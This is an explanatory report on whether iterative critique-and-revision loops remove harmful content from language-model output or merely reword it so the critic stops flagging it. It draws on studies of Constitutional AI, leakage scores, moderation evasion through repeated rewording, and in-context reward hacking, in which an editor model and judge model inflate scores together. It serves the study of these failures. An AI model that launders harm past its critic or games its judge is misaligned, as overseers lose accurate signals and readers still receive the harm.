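# Does iterative critique and revision remove harmful content or only rephrase it?

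## How a critique-and-revision loop works and what laundering would mean

Critique and revision is a method for improving what a language model writes. One model drafts a text, a critic lists its faults, and a model rewrites the draft to fix them. The cycle can run once or several times. Developers use it to get faster code or clearer prose, and since 2022 they have also used it for safety. In the safety version, the critic looks for problems such as insults, dangerous instructions, private details or insecure code, and the rewrite should remove them.

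When a critic no longer finds anything wrong with a text, that is only some evidence that the harm is gone, because a rewritten text can lose every feature the critic reacts to and still give a reader the same dangerous method or secret. This report uses the following terms to distinguish the two outcomes. The *generator* is the model that writes the first draft. The *critic* is the model, person or classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories such as harmful and harmless) that judges a draft and identifies its problems. The *reviser* is the model that rewrites the draft in response, and it is often the same model as the other two. A *round* is one pass of critique followed by revision. The *critic score* is how harmful the critic judges a text to be, while *residual harm* is the harm the text can still do after revision, measured independently of the critic in the loop. *Laundering*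 is revision that lowers the critic score while residual harm stays about the same.

### One round, step by step

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out the loop in its general form, with one model in all three roles and no extra training. Only the instructions change from role to role. The generator receives the user's request and produces a draft. The critic receives the request and the draft, and produces feedback in ordinary prose. The reviser receives the request, the draft and the feedback, and produces a new version, which goes back to the critic. If M(…) stands for the model's output given whatever is in the brackets, x for the request, yₜ for the version after t rounds and fₜ for the feedback on it, then:

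- y₀ = M(drafting instructions, x)
- fₜ = M(critique instructions, x, yₜ)
- yₜ₊₁ = M(revision instructions, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

Madaan and colleagues give the reviser the whole history of drafts and feedback so that it does not repeat its mistakes. The critic receives only the latest draft, so it cannot check whether a passage it criticized in the previous round was removed or only reworded.

The loop can end after a number of rounds the developer fixed in advance, or when the critic has nothing left to correct and puts a stop signal in its feedback. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third condition, convergence, which is the point at which the quality of the output stops changing. Whatever ends the loop, the user gets the last version. When the critic gives the stop signal, the goal of the procedure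 is in effect a version in which the critic finds nothing to correct.

How closely the reviser follows the critic varies a good deal by task. Madaan and colleagues asked for specific feedback that pointed to concrete phrases and proposed changes to them. On reversing the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with such feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. On making code faster, the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, so the feedback hardly mattered. Gains also shrank from round to round. On writing a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, then 46.7, then 49.7.

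Mathematics was the exception, with almost no gain. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that everything looked good, and gains of 5% or more appeared only when an outside source could identify wrong answers. None of the study's seven tasks concerned harmful content, but the maths result is still relevant to using such a loop for safety, because the loop cannot be relied on to fix problems that its critic misses.

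### Loops for answers and loops for training data

Self-Refine runs while a user waits. It calls the model several times for each answer, and any harmful content that remains goes straight to the user. Other loops run before release, and their revised texts are used to train a model. The developer can inspect or discard these texts first, but any harmful content the developer misses may affect every answer the trained model gives. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) used this kind of training to cut the success rate of attacks on the small model Llama 3-8B by 40.8%, but also saw clear signs of model collapse, a decline that can occur when a model learns from text it generated.

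The use of the loop for safety goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which described how the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels of harmful answers. Anthropic started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to bait it into harmful replies, which it often produced. Anthropic then used a critique request to have the model find ways in which its reply was "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", and a revision request to have it rewrite the reply without that content.

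Each such pair of requests expressed one principle of what the researchers called a constitution. They wrote 16 principles, many of them quite similar, and drew one at random for every round. Every prompt went through four rounds. There were 182,831 prompts, of which people had written 42,496 and a model the rest. At the end the researchers took a model that had not yet had any such training and fine-tuned it on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. (A second stage, reinforcement learning from a model's comparisons of finished answers, involved no revising.)

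The number of rounds was fixed, so the critic could not end the loop early. One of the published examples starts from a question about how to steal from a grocery store. The first revision removed all the advice on stealing and suggested food banks. The second critique described that reply as "perfect", but the model revised it anyway. The fourth critique was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children, and the next revision removed the statement that theft is illegal.

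The average harmlessness score rose with each of the four revisions, while the score for pure helpfulness fell. The number of principles made no significant difference. Bai and colleagues computed these scores with a 52-billion-parameter model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer (a preference model). They had trained it only on human judgements, and it was not the critic in the loop, so the result is stronger evidence than a critic's approval of its own work.

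The preference model's score is still a prediction of what crowdworkers would call less harmful, not a measure of what a reader can learn from the text. Bai and colleagues warned that such scores become less reliable at the high end. They also suspected that their preference models rewarded evasive answers, because the workers who supplied the comparisons had probably favoured such answers. When the researchers read samples, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that later ones brought only minor improvements. If scores keep rising after readers have stopped seeing much change, we cannot tell from the scores alone whether the later revisions made small real gains or only changed the tone.

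The critiques sampled from the 52-billion-parameter model were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts. Bai and colleagues then tried asking for a revision directly, without a critique. Small models did better with the critique, but it made no noticeable difference for large models. The researchers kept it mainly because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

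This is evidence against the simplest account of laundering, in which the reviser changes only the phrases the critic marked. The general instruction to remove harmful content apparently gave the large models enough guidance. But these cases were easy in one respect, because the reviser can discard an entire answer to a request for help with theft without losing anything of value. Removing harmful content is harder when the text has a legitimate purpose that it must still serve after revision.

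### What Anthropic does now

In January 2026 Anthropic wrote that its approach had "evolved significantly" since it first trained its Claude models with Constitutional AI in 2023. Anthropic has replaced the list of separate principles with a long constitution that explains the reasons behind Claude's intended values. Claude uses this constitution to write training conversations and responses, and to rank possible responses.

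*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude revises training data. For one dataset, in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas, Claude drafts a prompt and improves it, and a model writes a response. A new instance of Claude then reads the exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the response to fit it better. The model trained on this data misbehaved in about 1% of test scenarios, which included opportunities for blackmail and for sabotaging research. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out the final rewrite. For longer training documents, a new instance lists a draft's problems and writes an improved version, and a separate scoring step filters out documents that still do not fit the constitution.

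So revision is still in use and, at least for that data set, matters a great deal, but its purpose has changed since 2022. The drafts are no longer replies that a model was baited into, and the rewrite is meant to improve their reasoning more than to remove harm. The 19% describes how a trained model behaved, so it doesn't directly measure how much harm remains in a revised text. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter post on the same work, lists the parts of its alignment training as documents that fit the constitution, high-quality chat data and varied training environments. In the training section of its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic mentions synthetic data and the aim of matching the constitution's values, but does not discuss critique or revision.

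### A test on four small models

*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Menke and Tan, 2025) compares harm before and after revision more directly. Menke and Tan tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (versions of DeepSeek-R1, Gemma-2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5) that other developers had altered to remove the tendency to refuse. Otherwise, any improvement might have come from the models' earlier safety training and not from the loop. Each model answered 90 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, with 15 in each of six categories. It then criticised its own answer and rewrote it once. HarmBench's classifier judged both versions.

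Most of the models cut their rate of harmful responses by more than half. Qwen2.5 improved only a little because its critiques often missed the harm and its revisions occasionally made answers worse. Where revised answers were still harmful, Menke and Tan traced this mostly to critiques that missed the harm or revisions that added warnings but kept the harmful content. Requests about cybercrime were a particular problem because the models often justified their answers as educational.

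The second of those causes is a clear case of revision changing the surface of a response while leaving the harm in place. The classifier caught it, so an outside check can detect at least the crude version. The study is small, however, and 15 requests per category are too few for much confidence in the differences between categories. Menke and Tan's original workshop abstract reports a significant reduction only for the Llama-based models, so the result for Gemma-2 is less certain. The revision prompt also included an instruction to refuse politely if the question itself was harmful. Many of the successes may therefore be refusals, which are weak evidence that a model can remove a dangerous detail from a text that it has to keep.

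### Five kinds of revision

As a harmless example, suppose a company has chosen which firm to buy from a shortlist of four that its staff know: Arden, an English pump maker; Birch, a Dutch ship broker; Corran, a Norwegian maker of refrigerated containers; and Dunmore, an Irish software firm. A manager asks a model for a memo to the finance department that must not reveal the choice. The draft reads: "In March we will buy Corran, the Norwegian maker of refrigerated containers. Finance should set aside two people to merge the accounts." The critic objects that the memo gives away the target.

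The reviser can respond in at least five ways. In the first four the sentence about the finance department stays as it was.

| Kind of revision | Revised memo | What a colleague can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | "In March we will buy one of the four companies on the shortlist." | Nothing new; a guess is right one time in four |
| Dilution | "All four companies impressed the board, and we thank everyone involved. In March we will buy Corran, the Norwegian maker of refrigerated containers. Please treat this as confidential." | Corran |
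| Abstraction | "In March we will buy a Nordic manufacturer." | Corran, the only Nordic firm of the four |
| Rewording | "Come spring, the people from Norway who build chilled shipping boxes will be joining us." | Corran |
| Reframing | "Whenever we buy a company, Finance sets aside two people to merge the accounts. They start with the payroll." | Nothing new |

*Removal* means revising the text so that a reader can no longer get the harmful content from it. *Dilution* keeps the harmful passage and adds harmless text around it, as Menke and Tan's models did with their warnings. *Abstraction* replaces specific details with a more general account of the same thing. *Rewording* says the same thing in other words. *Reframing* replaces the request with a safer task and answers that instead. For example, the manager who wanted an announcement got a general note on procedure, and the would-be shoplifter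 was referred to a food bank.

Removal is defined by the result, while the other four categories are defined by what the reviser did, so the categories can overlap. "A Nordic manufacturer" identifies Corran, but "a European manufacturer" leaves two candidates and "a European company" leaves all four, so an abstraction that goes far enough is also a removal. Reframing, by contrast, can fail to remove the secret. If the note on procedure adds that the two people should begin by converting the accounts from Norwegian kroner, it reveals the secret again, even though it does not mention a purchase in March. How much a revision hides depends on what its readers already know. Someone who had never seen the shortlist would learn far less from "Nordic" than the staff would.

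### Laundering without intent

Suppose the critic only checks for company names. The draft fails, but the abstraction and the rewording both pass, so the loop stops at either one. The rewording is laundering, because the critic's score falls from its maximum to zero while a colleague can still name the target with certainty. The abstraction, "a European manufacturer", lowers the colleague's chance of being right from certainty to one in two, which is a partial removal.

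This can happen without any intent to deceive. The reviser has to answer the objection and keep the memo useful, and "a Nordic manufacturer" does both. An honest human editor told only to remove the name might write the same phrase. The problem lies in the loop's design, because if the loop ends when the critic stops objecting, hiding the harm from the critic works as well as removing it. Specific feedback may add to the problem, since the reviser can answer an objection to one phrase by substituting another. Loops with a fixed number of rounds, like the one in Constitutional AI, depend less on the critic's approval, although the reviser still works from the critic's objections.

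Evidence of laundering is thus not evidence of scheming. Subtle leaks that remain after revision are not always evidence of laundering, either. Suppose the company's managers write hundreds of memos, some that name the target and others that only hint at it. If the loop properly cleans every memo that names the target but leaves the hints in place, only hints will remain. The remaining leaks will be subtler on average than the original ones, even though no name was turned into a hint. This is a *selection effect*, and comparing averages from before and after the loop is not enough to distinguish it from laundering. One has to follow each memo from its draft to its final version.

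The harm in the memo comes from its information, as it does in instructions for making a weapon. The damage depends on what a reader knows or can do afterwards, so rephrasing the same facts does not remove it. But much of the harm in an insult lies in the wording, so a reviser that turns a slur into a civil statement of disagreement removes most of the harm. Some may remain, since contempt can survive in polite language as *implicit harm*, which a text conveys by implication, context or tone without openly offensive words.

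Harmful expression and harmful information call for different tests. To test expression, one can ask the people a text is about, or others who know the context, how it comes across. For information, the natural choice is an *inference test*, which measures what a reader or a model can work out about the removed content from the revised text. Bai and colleagues used a critique request that put racist and toxic content in the same sentence as dangerous and illegal content, and they measured harmlessness with a single score. Such a score can improve when a reviser softens the tone of a hostile answer but leaves in every step of its instructions.

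## How to measure what a reader can still learn from revised text

How much a reader learns from a revised text depends partly on what the reader already knew, so a pass or fail on the text alone cannot show how much it still reveals. To measure this, a tester has to ask a reader about the information the revision was meant to remove, both before and after the reader sees the revised text.

The first of those questions is easy to leave out, and leaving it out can ruin the result, because readers often guess correctly. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, invented sixteen firms with public records and private affairs, and put 128 questions about the private affairs to six readers, four of them language models. None of the six ever answered 56 of the questions correctly. Most of every reader's score could have come from always giving the most common answer. Al Ameen splits such a score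 into parts:

accuracy = leakage rate × reading accuracy + lucky guesses

The leakage rate is the share of questions that the public record answers, and reading accuracy is how often the reader gets those questions right. Only the leakage rate is a property of the text. Suppose 100 colleagues read a version of the company purchase memo that gives nothing away, and a tester asks each of them to name the target. About 25 will correctly guess Corran because the shortlist has four firms. Without a baseline for guessing, this would look like a leak.

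### A leakage score

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a score based on the before-and-after comparison. They call it impermissible information leakage, or IIL:

IIL = p(after) × log(p(after) / p(before))

Here p(before) and p(after) are the probabilities that the reader gives to the true answer before and after reading. The ratio measures how many times more confident the reader has become. Its logarithm is zero if nothing has changed, and successive gains add up, so two doublings of confidence count for twice as much as one. In Glukhov and colleagues' tests, the reader was a language model answering multiple-choice questions, and they took p from the probabilities it gave the options.

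The formula multiplies the logarithm by p(after) because the ratio alone treats very different situations alike. If one reader goes from 0.1 to 0.9 and another from 0.001 to 0.009, both have become nine times more confident, and the natural logarithm of the ratio is 2.20 for both. But the first reader now more or less knows the answer, while the second still has almost no idea. Weighting by the final belief gives the first reader 1.98 and the second 0.02.

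In the memo example, a colleague who knows only the shortlist starts at 0.25. The table shows the draft and three possible revisions, with the colleague's assumed beliefs after reading each one.

| How the memo describes the target | Belief in Corran after reading | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| "Corran, the Norwegian maker of refrigerated containers" (draft) | 1.00 | 1.39 |
| "a company whose products go to sea" | 0.70 | 0.72 |
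| "a company with customers in shipping" | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| "one of the four companies on the shortlist" | 0.25 | 0 |

All three revisions pass a critic that checks only for the company's name, but the first retains about half of the draft's leakage, the second about a seventh, and the third none.

The score has no fixed maximum. A reader who becomes certain scores log(1 / p(before)), which is 1.39 for a shortlist of four and 4.61 for a shortlist of a hundred, so comparing revisions of one text is safer than comparing scores for different secrets. Even a complete disclosure scores almost nothing if the reader is a model that already knows the fact, because p(before) is then close to 1. Glukhov and colleagues therefore skipped questions on which their reader was already close to certain. The problem matters for hazardous information because the models that are best at reading a technical text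 often know its subject already.

### Text that misleads the reader

The score also falls below zero when a text makes the reader less confident in the truth. If the reviser hints at Birch, the Dutch ship broker, and the colleague's belief in Corran drops to 0.05, the leakage is −0.08. A lie therefore scores better than an honest removal. Glukhov and colleagues accept this because they care about whether a user reaches a forbidden conclusion, and a user who is sure of a wrong conclusion hasn't reached the forbidden one.

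A leakage score that counts only gains in confidence in the true value can rate a revised text as private even when a reader could still recover the information. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* with a deliberately bad editor, which was supposed to remove the patient's sex from medical case descriptions. Where an ordinary editor would have blacked out a word such as "she" or "wife", theirs wrote the opposite, "he" or "husband". Their score ranked this editor the most private of all those they scored on the same cases, because the model that served as the reader inferred the wrong sex in 74% of them. When they told the model about the swap, its average probability for the true sex rose from 0.252 to 0.769.

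The same editor ranked sixth of eight on a measure of how well the reader could tell male and female patients apart, even if it swapped the labels. Duong and colleagues recommend counting separately how often a reader's belief in the truth rises, falls or stays near the baseline. When the editing rule is public, they also recommend repeating the test with a reader who knows it. In a critique loop, the rule is often easy to guess. A reader who knows that the critic objects to company names can look for the description that replaced a name.

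### Which reader to use

The choice of reader model affects the result more than most other choices in the test. Duong and colleagues used models from three families to compare pairs of edited texts. Changing the family altered 124 of 504 verdicts on which text leaked less. Only five of these verdicts reversed; in the other 119, a statistically clear difference appeared or disappeared. Rankings are therefore fairly robust, but a claim that one revision is measurably safer than another may depend on the model used to read them.

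A weak reader can make any revision look safe because it misses information that is still there. Al Ameen's remedy is to write documents that state the answer plainly, add them to the record and check whether the reader finds the answer. If the reader misses the planted answer, its failure to find information in revised text is not evidence that the revision removed it. Even a capable reader's result is only a lower bound on what can be learned, because someone with more time, background knowledge or access might learn more. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), which studies how secrets in a model's input can be inferred from its harmless-looking replies, treats its measurements as lower bounds on what an adversary with access to the model's internals could extract.

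A drawback of multiple-choice questions is that they show the reader the true answer among the options. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an open-ended test instead. An agent negotiated for a client, and a second model, which had never seen the client's private record, wrote down whatever private facts it could reconstruct from the agent's reply. A judge then compared these with the record and gave each protected fact a recoverability score between 0 and 1, with more weight for serious disclosures. This is closer to what a real reader does, but the score doesn't account for what the second model could have guessed without the reply, so a lucky guess at a tenant's budget would count as a leak.

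### A limit on leakage, and its price

A developer who can measure leakage could try to guarantee that it stays small. Glukhov and colleagues define a censorship mechanism as any procedure that takes a model's answer and determines what the user receives, so a reviser counts as one. The mechanism achieves *information censorship* if its expected leakage, the average IIL over all the responses the user might get, never exceeds a chosen limit ε. The limit must hold for every question a user could ask and every starting belief in a set that the developer specifies.

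A reader rarely sees only one exchange. Suppose that one revised memo calls the target "a manufacturer", which leaves Arden and Corran, and another calls it "a company from outside Britain and Ireland", which leaves Birch and Corran. Each memo alone raises the colleague's belief in the correct answer to 0.5 and leaks 0.35. Someone who reads both knows that the target is Corran, and the leakage is 1.39. For k separate exchanges, Glukhov and colleagues bound the average leakage by kε plus a term for any dependence between the answers that the truth does not explain. Because the bound applies to an average, a particular pair of memos can leak more. In their experiment, a language model's harmless-looking answers together provided hazardous knowledge.

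The simplest mechanism that they analyse does not edit anything. It passes on the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns a safe reply, such as an empty one, with

t = ε / (worst expected leakage), or 1 if that is smaller

If answers to the worst question leak 0.3 on average and the limit is 0.03, users get a real answer one time in ten and the safe reply otherwise. If the safe reply leaks nothing and is useless, usefulness also falls to a tenth.

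A reviser could hope to do better by removing only the harmful part. Glukhov and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which applies to every mechanism that keeps to the limit. They assume that a legitimate user also wants to learn the answer to some question, and that the value of a response is the information it provides about that answer. Then

usefulness ≤ ε + H + R

H is the uncertainty that would remain about the user's answer if the answer to the harmful question were known. R is how much the response reveals about the permitted answers to the harmful question. The bound has to hold for every harmful question and every starting belief in the set, so the smallest H + R determines it.

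The proof bounds the information a response gives about the user's question by the sum of two amounts. The first is the information it gives about the harmful question. This consists of information about forbidden answers, which the mechanism limits to ε, and information about permitted answers, which is R. The second is the information the response would still give about the user's question to someone who knew the harmful answer. This cannot exceed H, because nobody can learn more than they were uncertain about.

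The bound limits the memo when the information the finance department needs would reveal the target. If the department needs to know how many people to set aside, and the number would be two for any of the four firms, the memo can include it without hinting at the target. If the department needs to know which currency to buy, the answer is kroner. Only Corran is Norwegian, so H is zero, and no wording can give the department that answer while keeping the target secret from it. The permitted conclusions about the target are the three wrong companies, so raising R would mean pointing the department to one of them.

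Glukhov and colleagues conclude that proper defences will "inevitably sacrifice utility for benign users". The general theorem is somewhat weaker. It sets an upper limit on usefulness that is low only when the legitimate and harmful questions share much of their answer, so a user with an unrelated question need not lose anything. The overlap is often large for dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. If a reviser appears to have kept all the usefulness of such a text, it has probably kept much of the harm.

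### Can a rewrite add information?

It seems natural to assume that a revision is at worst as harmful as its draft. For information there is a theorem that comes close to this, the data-processing inequality. Write S for the secret, D for the draft and R for the revised text. If the reviser knows nothing about the secret except what is in the draft, then S affects R only through D, and

I(S; R) ≤ I(S; D)

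where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another on average. Copying, summarising, translating or scrambling the draft cannot make it reveal more about the secret than it already did. Glukhov and colleagues prove a version of this for their own measure, in which the person who does the processing is the adversary, working through the answers received.

The application to revision is this report's own argument. The condition fails in the usual loop because the reviser is a language model with information from outside the draft. Suppose the draft mentions only "one of the four companies on the shortlist", the critic says this is vague, and the reviser, which has the board's decision in its instructions, writes "a Nordic manufacturer". The leakage rises from 0 to 1.39 in one round. Similarly, if a draft omits a hazardous fact or gets it wrong, a reviser asked for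 a clearer or more accurate text may supply the correct fact from its training.

Using a reviser that has no information about the secret helps little if the critic has some. A critique that flags the mention of a purchase "because Corran is confidential" gives the reviser the name. The inequality protects a loop only if neither the critic nor the reviser has more information about the secret than the draft contains. Few models meet that condition for hazardous knowledge that is in textbooks or on the web.

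Even when the condition holds, a revision can tell some readers more than the draft did, because mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited ability to work things out. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define an alternative for readers with limits. Given a set V of methods that a reader can use to predict the secret, usable information is how much better the best of those methods does with the text than without it. Processing can create usable information. An encrypted message and its plain text contain the same information in the ordinary sense, but most people can use only the plain text. If the draft of the memo had described Corran in Norwegian, a reviser that translated it would have told most of the staff something new without knowing anything about Corran beyond what the draft said.

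A tester can look for both effects by measuring the reader's belief about the secret after the draft and again after the revision. If the revision leaks more than the draft, the tester should give the draft to a stronger reader. If that reader finds the secret there, the revision probably made existing information easier to use. If not, the critic or the reviser more likely supplied the information.

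### Other ways to judge a revised text

Inference tests are laborious because somebody has to know the secret and write questions about it for every text, so most evaluations use an easier method. The obvious one is to ask people whether a text still looks harmful, which works better for insults and contempt than for information a reader has to infer. In *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), 85 people judged what to remove from documents. They agreed with the benchmark's labels on 89.4% of the passages that clearly had to be removed, 94.1% of those that were clearly safe, and 47.7% of those where the answer depended on context. A revision loop tends to leave these context-dependent passages in, and a rater who has never seen the shortlist has no reason to object to "a Nordic manufacturer".

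Severity graders, usually language models with a scoring guide, place a text on a scale of harm. Unlike a pass or fail, a scale can register partial improvement, but it still rates the text, not what a reader can learn from it. Tone can also affect the grade. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that apologetic wording misled most of the models it tested as safety evaluators. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), Zhou, Ye and colleagues added fixed text around 600 replies, without changing the replies, and had eight automatic judges decide whether each reply was harmful. Most judges' verdicts barely changed, but among the vulnerable judges, additions that changed only the tone altered up to 2.1% of verdicts. That effect is small, and an instruction to ignore tone reduced one judge's weakness about tenfold. It still matters for revised text because revisers tend to add apologies and warnings, which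 can improve a grade without removing any harmful content.

Checking propositions one at a time comes closer to an inference test. The tester lists the separate facts that a reader could infer from the draft and checks whether each can still be inferred from the revision, as Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) do in *RedacBench*. This shows which harmful and harmless facts survived. But each answer is yes or no, so the tester has to count a belief of 0.40 or 0.70 as one or the other. The method can also miss what individually harmless facts reveal together, like the two descriptions that identified Corran, unless the tester listed the combination.

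Inference tests are also limited because they measure what a reader believes, not what the reader can do. The two are nearly the same for a company secret, but not for laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes gains in knowledge from what it calls real uplift, a gain in the ability to carry out the work. A table of earlier studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) shows how much the two can differ. In one study, access to language models made 57 novices 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks. In a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices, access brought no significant gain on the main outcome and a modest benefit at intermediate steps. The trial's report, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), warns that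 results for individual tasks are hard to interpret because participants chose which tasks to attempt, and that newer specialised models make fewer errors. A low leakage score is good evidence that a revision removed hazardous information, provided that the reader was capable and did not already know the answer. A high score shows that the information survived, but not how much closer it brings anyone to using it.

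## What critics miss and how repeated revision selects for it

Every critic overlooks some kinds of harm, and a revision loop tends to leave those kinds behind. Suppose that each of 100 memos contains one harmful passage. The critic can see 80 of these passages, and each round of revision removes 80% of the ones it can see. It never sees the other 20, perhaps because they only hint at a secret. After r rounds, the number of harmful passages left is

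20 + 80 × 0.2ʳ

Averaged over many batches, 36 harmful passages remain after one round, 23.2 after two and 20.64 after three. Passages that the critic cannot detect make up 20% of the harmful passages at the start and about 97% after three rounds.

This selection effect can be large. If outside readers rated each obvious passage 8 out of 10 for harm and each hint 4, the average rating would drop from 7.2 to 4.1 in three rounds even though no passage became milder. The critic's own count of harmful passages would fall by more than 99%, from 80 to 0.64, while the actual number would fall by 79%.

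A fourth round with the same critic would remove about half a passage on average. A round with a different critic that could detect only ten of the hints would remove eight, at the same 80% rate. After the first few rounds, a critic that misses different things would remove far more than another round with the same critic.

Real critics also find some kinds of problem much more easily than others, though the division is less neat. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6, reviewing each piece in a fresh session, found 27% of them, including 48% of the factual errors but only 13% of the errors of context, such as a solution that would not work in its intended setting. An automatic procedure matched the model's findings to the planted errors and may have missed some correct findings. The planted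 errors were ordinary mistakes, not harmful content, but "a Nordic manufacturer" is likewise a problem only in context.

A critic can also notice a feature and misjudge it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of using language models as judges in production. One judge gave a program that never released the memory it used 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. The judge also gave 4 to a library that contained live credentials and silently discarded every error, and praised the error handling as defensive. Asking such a judge to read more carefully would probably not help, since it had already described the fault.

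### When the reviser chooses among rewrites

In the example so far, revision either removes a passage or leaves it alone. A real reviser can also reword a passage so that the critic no longer detects it. Suppose that in each round the reviser removes 60% of the passages the critic can detect, rewords 20% so that the critic can't detect them, and leaves 20% unchanged. The last column of the table shows the results.

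| After round | Harm the critic sees | Harm left if revision only removes | Harm left if it also rewords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (draft) | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 16 | 36 | 52 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 23.2 | 42.4 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 20.64 | 40.48 |

The critic reports the same progress in both cases, and the share of the remaining harm that it cannot detect is almost the same (97% and 98%). But the loop that rewords leaves about twice as much harm, and the extra harm comes from laundering.

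Laundering becomes more likely when the reviser writes several versions and keeps the one with the best critic score. Suppose one rewrite in ten keeps the harm in a form the critic does not detect. The chance of producing at least one such rewrite is 10% with a single version and 81% with 16 versions (1 − 0.9¹⁶). The critic gives that rewrite the same top score as one that removes the harm. If the loop also rewards clear and informative text, the rewrite that kept the harm will often be selected because it keeps more of the content.

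Some published loops do choose by the critic's preference. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for building training data in which one model revises an answer, compares it with the previous version and continues only if it prefers the new one, for at most ten rounds. GPT-4 preferred the results to the best of ten unrevised answers 98.4% of the time. On making up acronyms, a task with an objective measure, accuracy was 81.2%, against 74.8% for answers written in one go. Preference rates and accuracy are not directly comparable, but the gain in accuracy is more modest, and the preference rate depends entirely on another language model's judgment.

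Repeated revision is even better at getting harmful content past critics when the rewording is deliberate. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that moderation models missed far more harmful posts after repeated rewording guided by feedback than a single check would suggest. After twelve rounds, seven leading models missed 80.3% on average.

### Following each passage from draft to final version

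Even an accurate count of the harmful passages left at the end cannot distinguish laundering, where revision rewords harm so that the critic misses it, from a selection effect, where the remaining harm is what the critic could never detect. If the critic had been unable to detect 40 harmful passages from the start, a loop that deleted every passage the critic flagged and reworded nothing would also finish with about 40.

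The tester instead has to follow each harmful passage in the draft, or each harmful fact that a reader could infer from it, and record whether the critic objects and whether an independent reader can still get the harm. The tester repeats both checks after each round. A passage has been laundered if the critic flagged it in the draft and no longer flags it, although the reader can still get the harm from it. There are no laundered passages in the example without rewording and 19.84 in the example with rewording, about half of the hidden harm that remains after three rounds.

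Some passages will appear to cross over by chance, because critics are not fully consistent. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had 11 models judge the same pairs of replies twice, at a setting that should have made the verdicts repeatable. Even so, 5.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts changed. Running the critic twice on unrevised drafts would show how many crossings to expect by chance.

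It also helps to follow individual texts because a rising average can hide texts that got worse. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), the average score rose from 59% to 76% over three rounds, but 16 of the 147 runs ended with a lower score than their first submission. Studies of harmful text could copy two of the paper's controls, in which six other graders scored the same work and some writers revised twice without feedback.

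### One model as both author and judge

The clearest demonstration that revisions drift toward what the judge rewards comes from models that are now old. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 edit essays using its own feedback, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4. They were looking for what they call *in-context reward hacking*, in which the judge's score rises while the quality that people see stays the same or falls. The process involves no training and takes place entirely within a growing exchange between the editor and the judge.

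The experiment began with 23 college application essays that people had written. In each round, the judge commented on the essay and scored it from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and the author rewrote it using the comments and scores. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, counting the original. The author and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds, which made four combinations. Each model revised every essay under all four, producing 92 sequences of essays.

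To find out whether the essays were really improving, Pan and colleagues hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds and gave them the same scoring guide. Three of them rated each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same sequence. A second copy of the judge also rated the GPT-3.5 essays one at a time, without access to the exchange or any influence on the edits.

The judge in the GPT-3.5 loop and the human raters gave similar scores to the original essays, but the judge scored the edited essays much higher than people did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. The copy that had not seen the exchange gave scores that stayed close to the human ones. So GPT-3.5 could rate these essays roughly as people did, and something about taking part in the loop changed its ratings.

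The gap appears to depend on shared context. It was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger when both saw three than when both saw one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of context alone cannot explain this, because the unequal pair saw more in total than the pair that saw one round each. Pan and colleagues suspect that an author and a judge built on the same model misread the scoring guide in the same ways. They did not test two different models, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the shared model from that of the shared history.

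With GPT-3.5, the human and judge scores both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For the other criteria, the human scores levelled off after one round or fell in the last few. One published sequence shows how this can happen. The judge's first feedback was that an essay about leading a school choral speaking team lacked vivid sensory description. The author replaced many words but added hardly any new detail, yet the score for detail rose from 5 to 8, with praise for the vivid description followed by a request for deeper reflection. The author added two general sentences about leadership at the end, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the next round the author returned the text unchanged, and the score for detail fell from 9 to 7.

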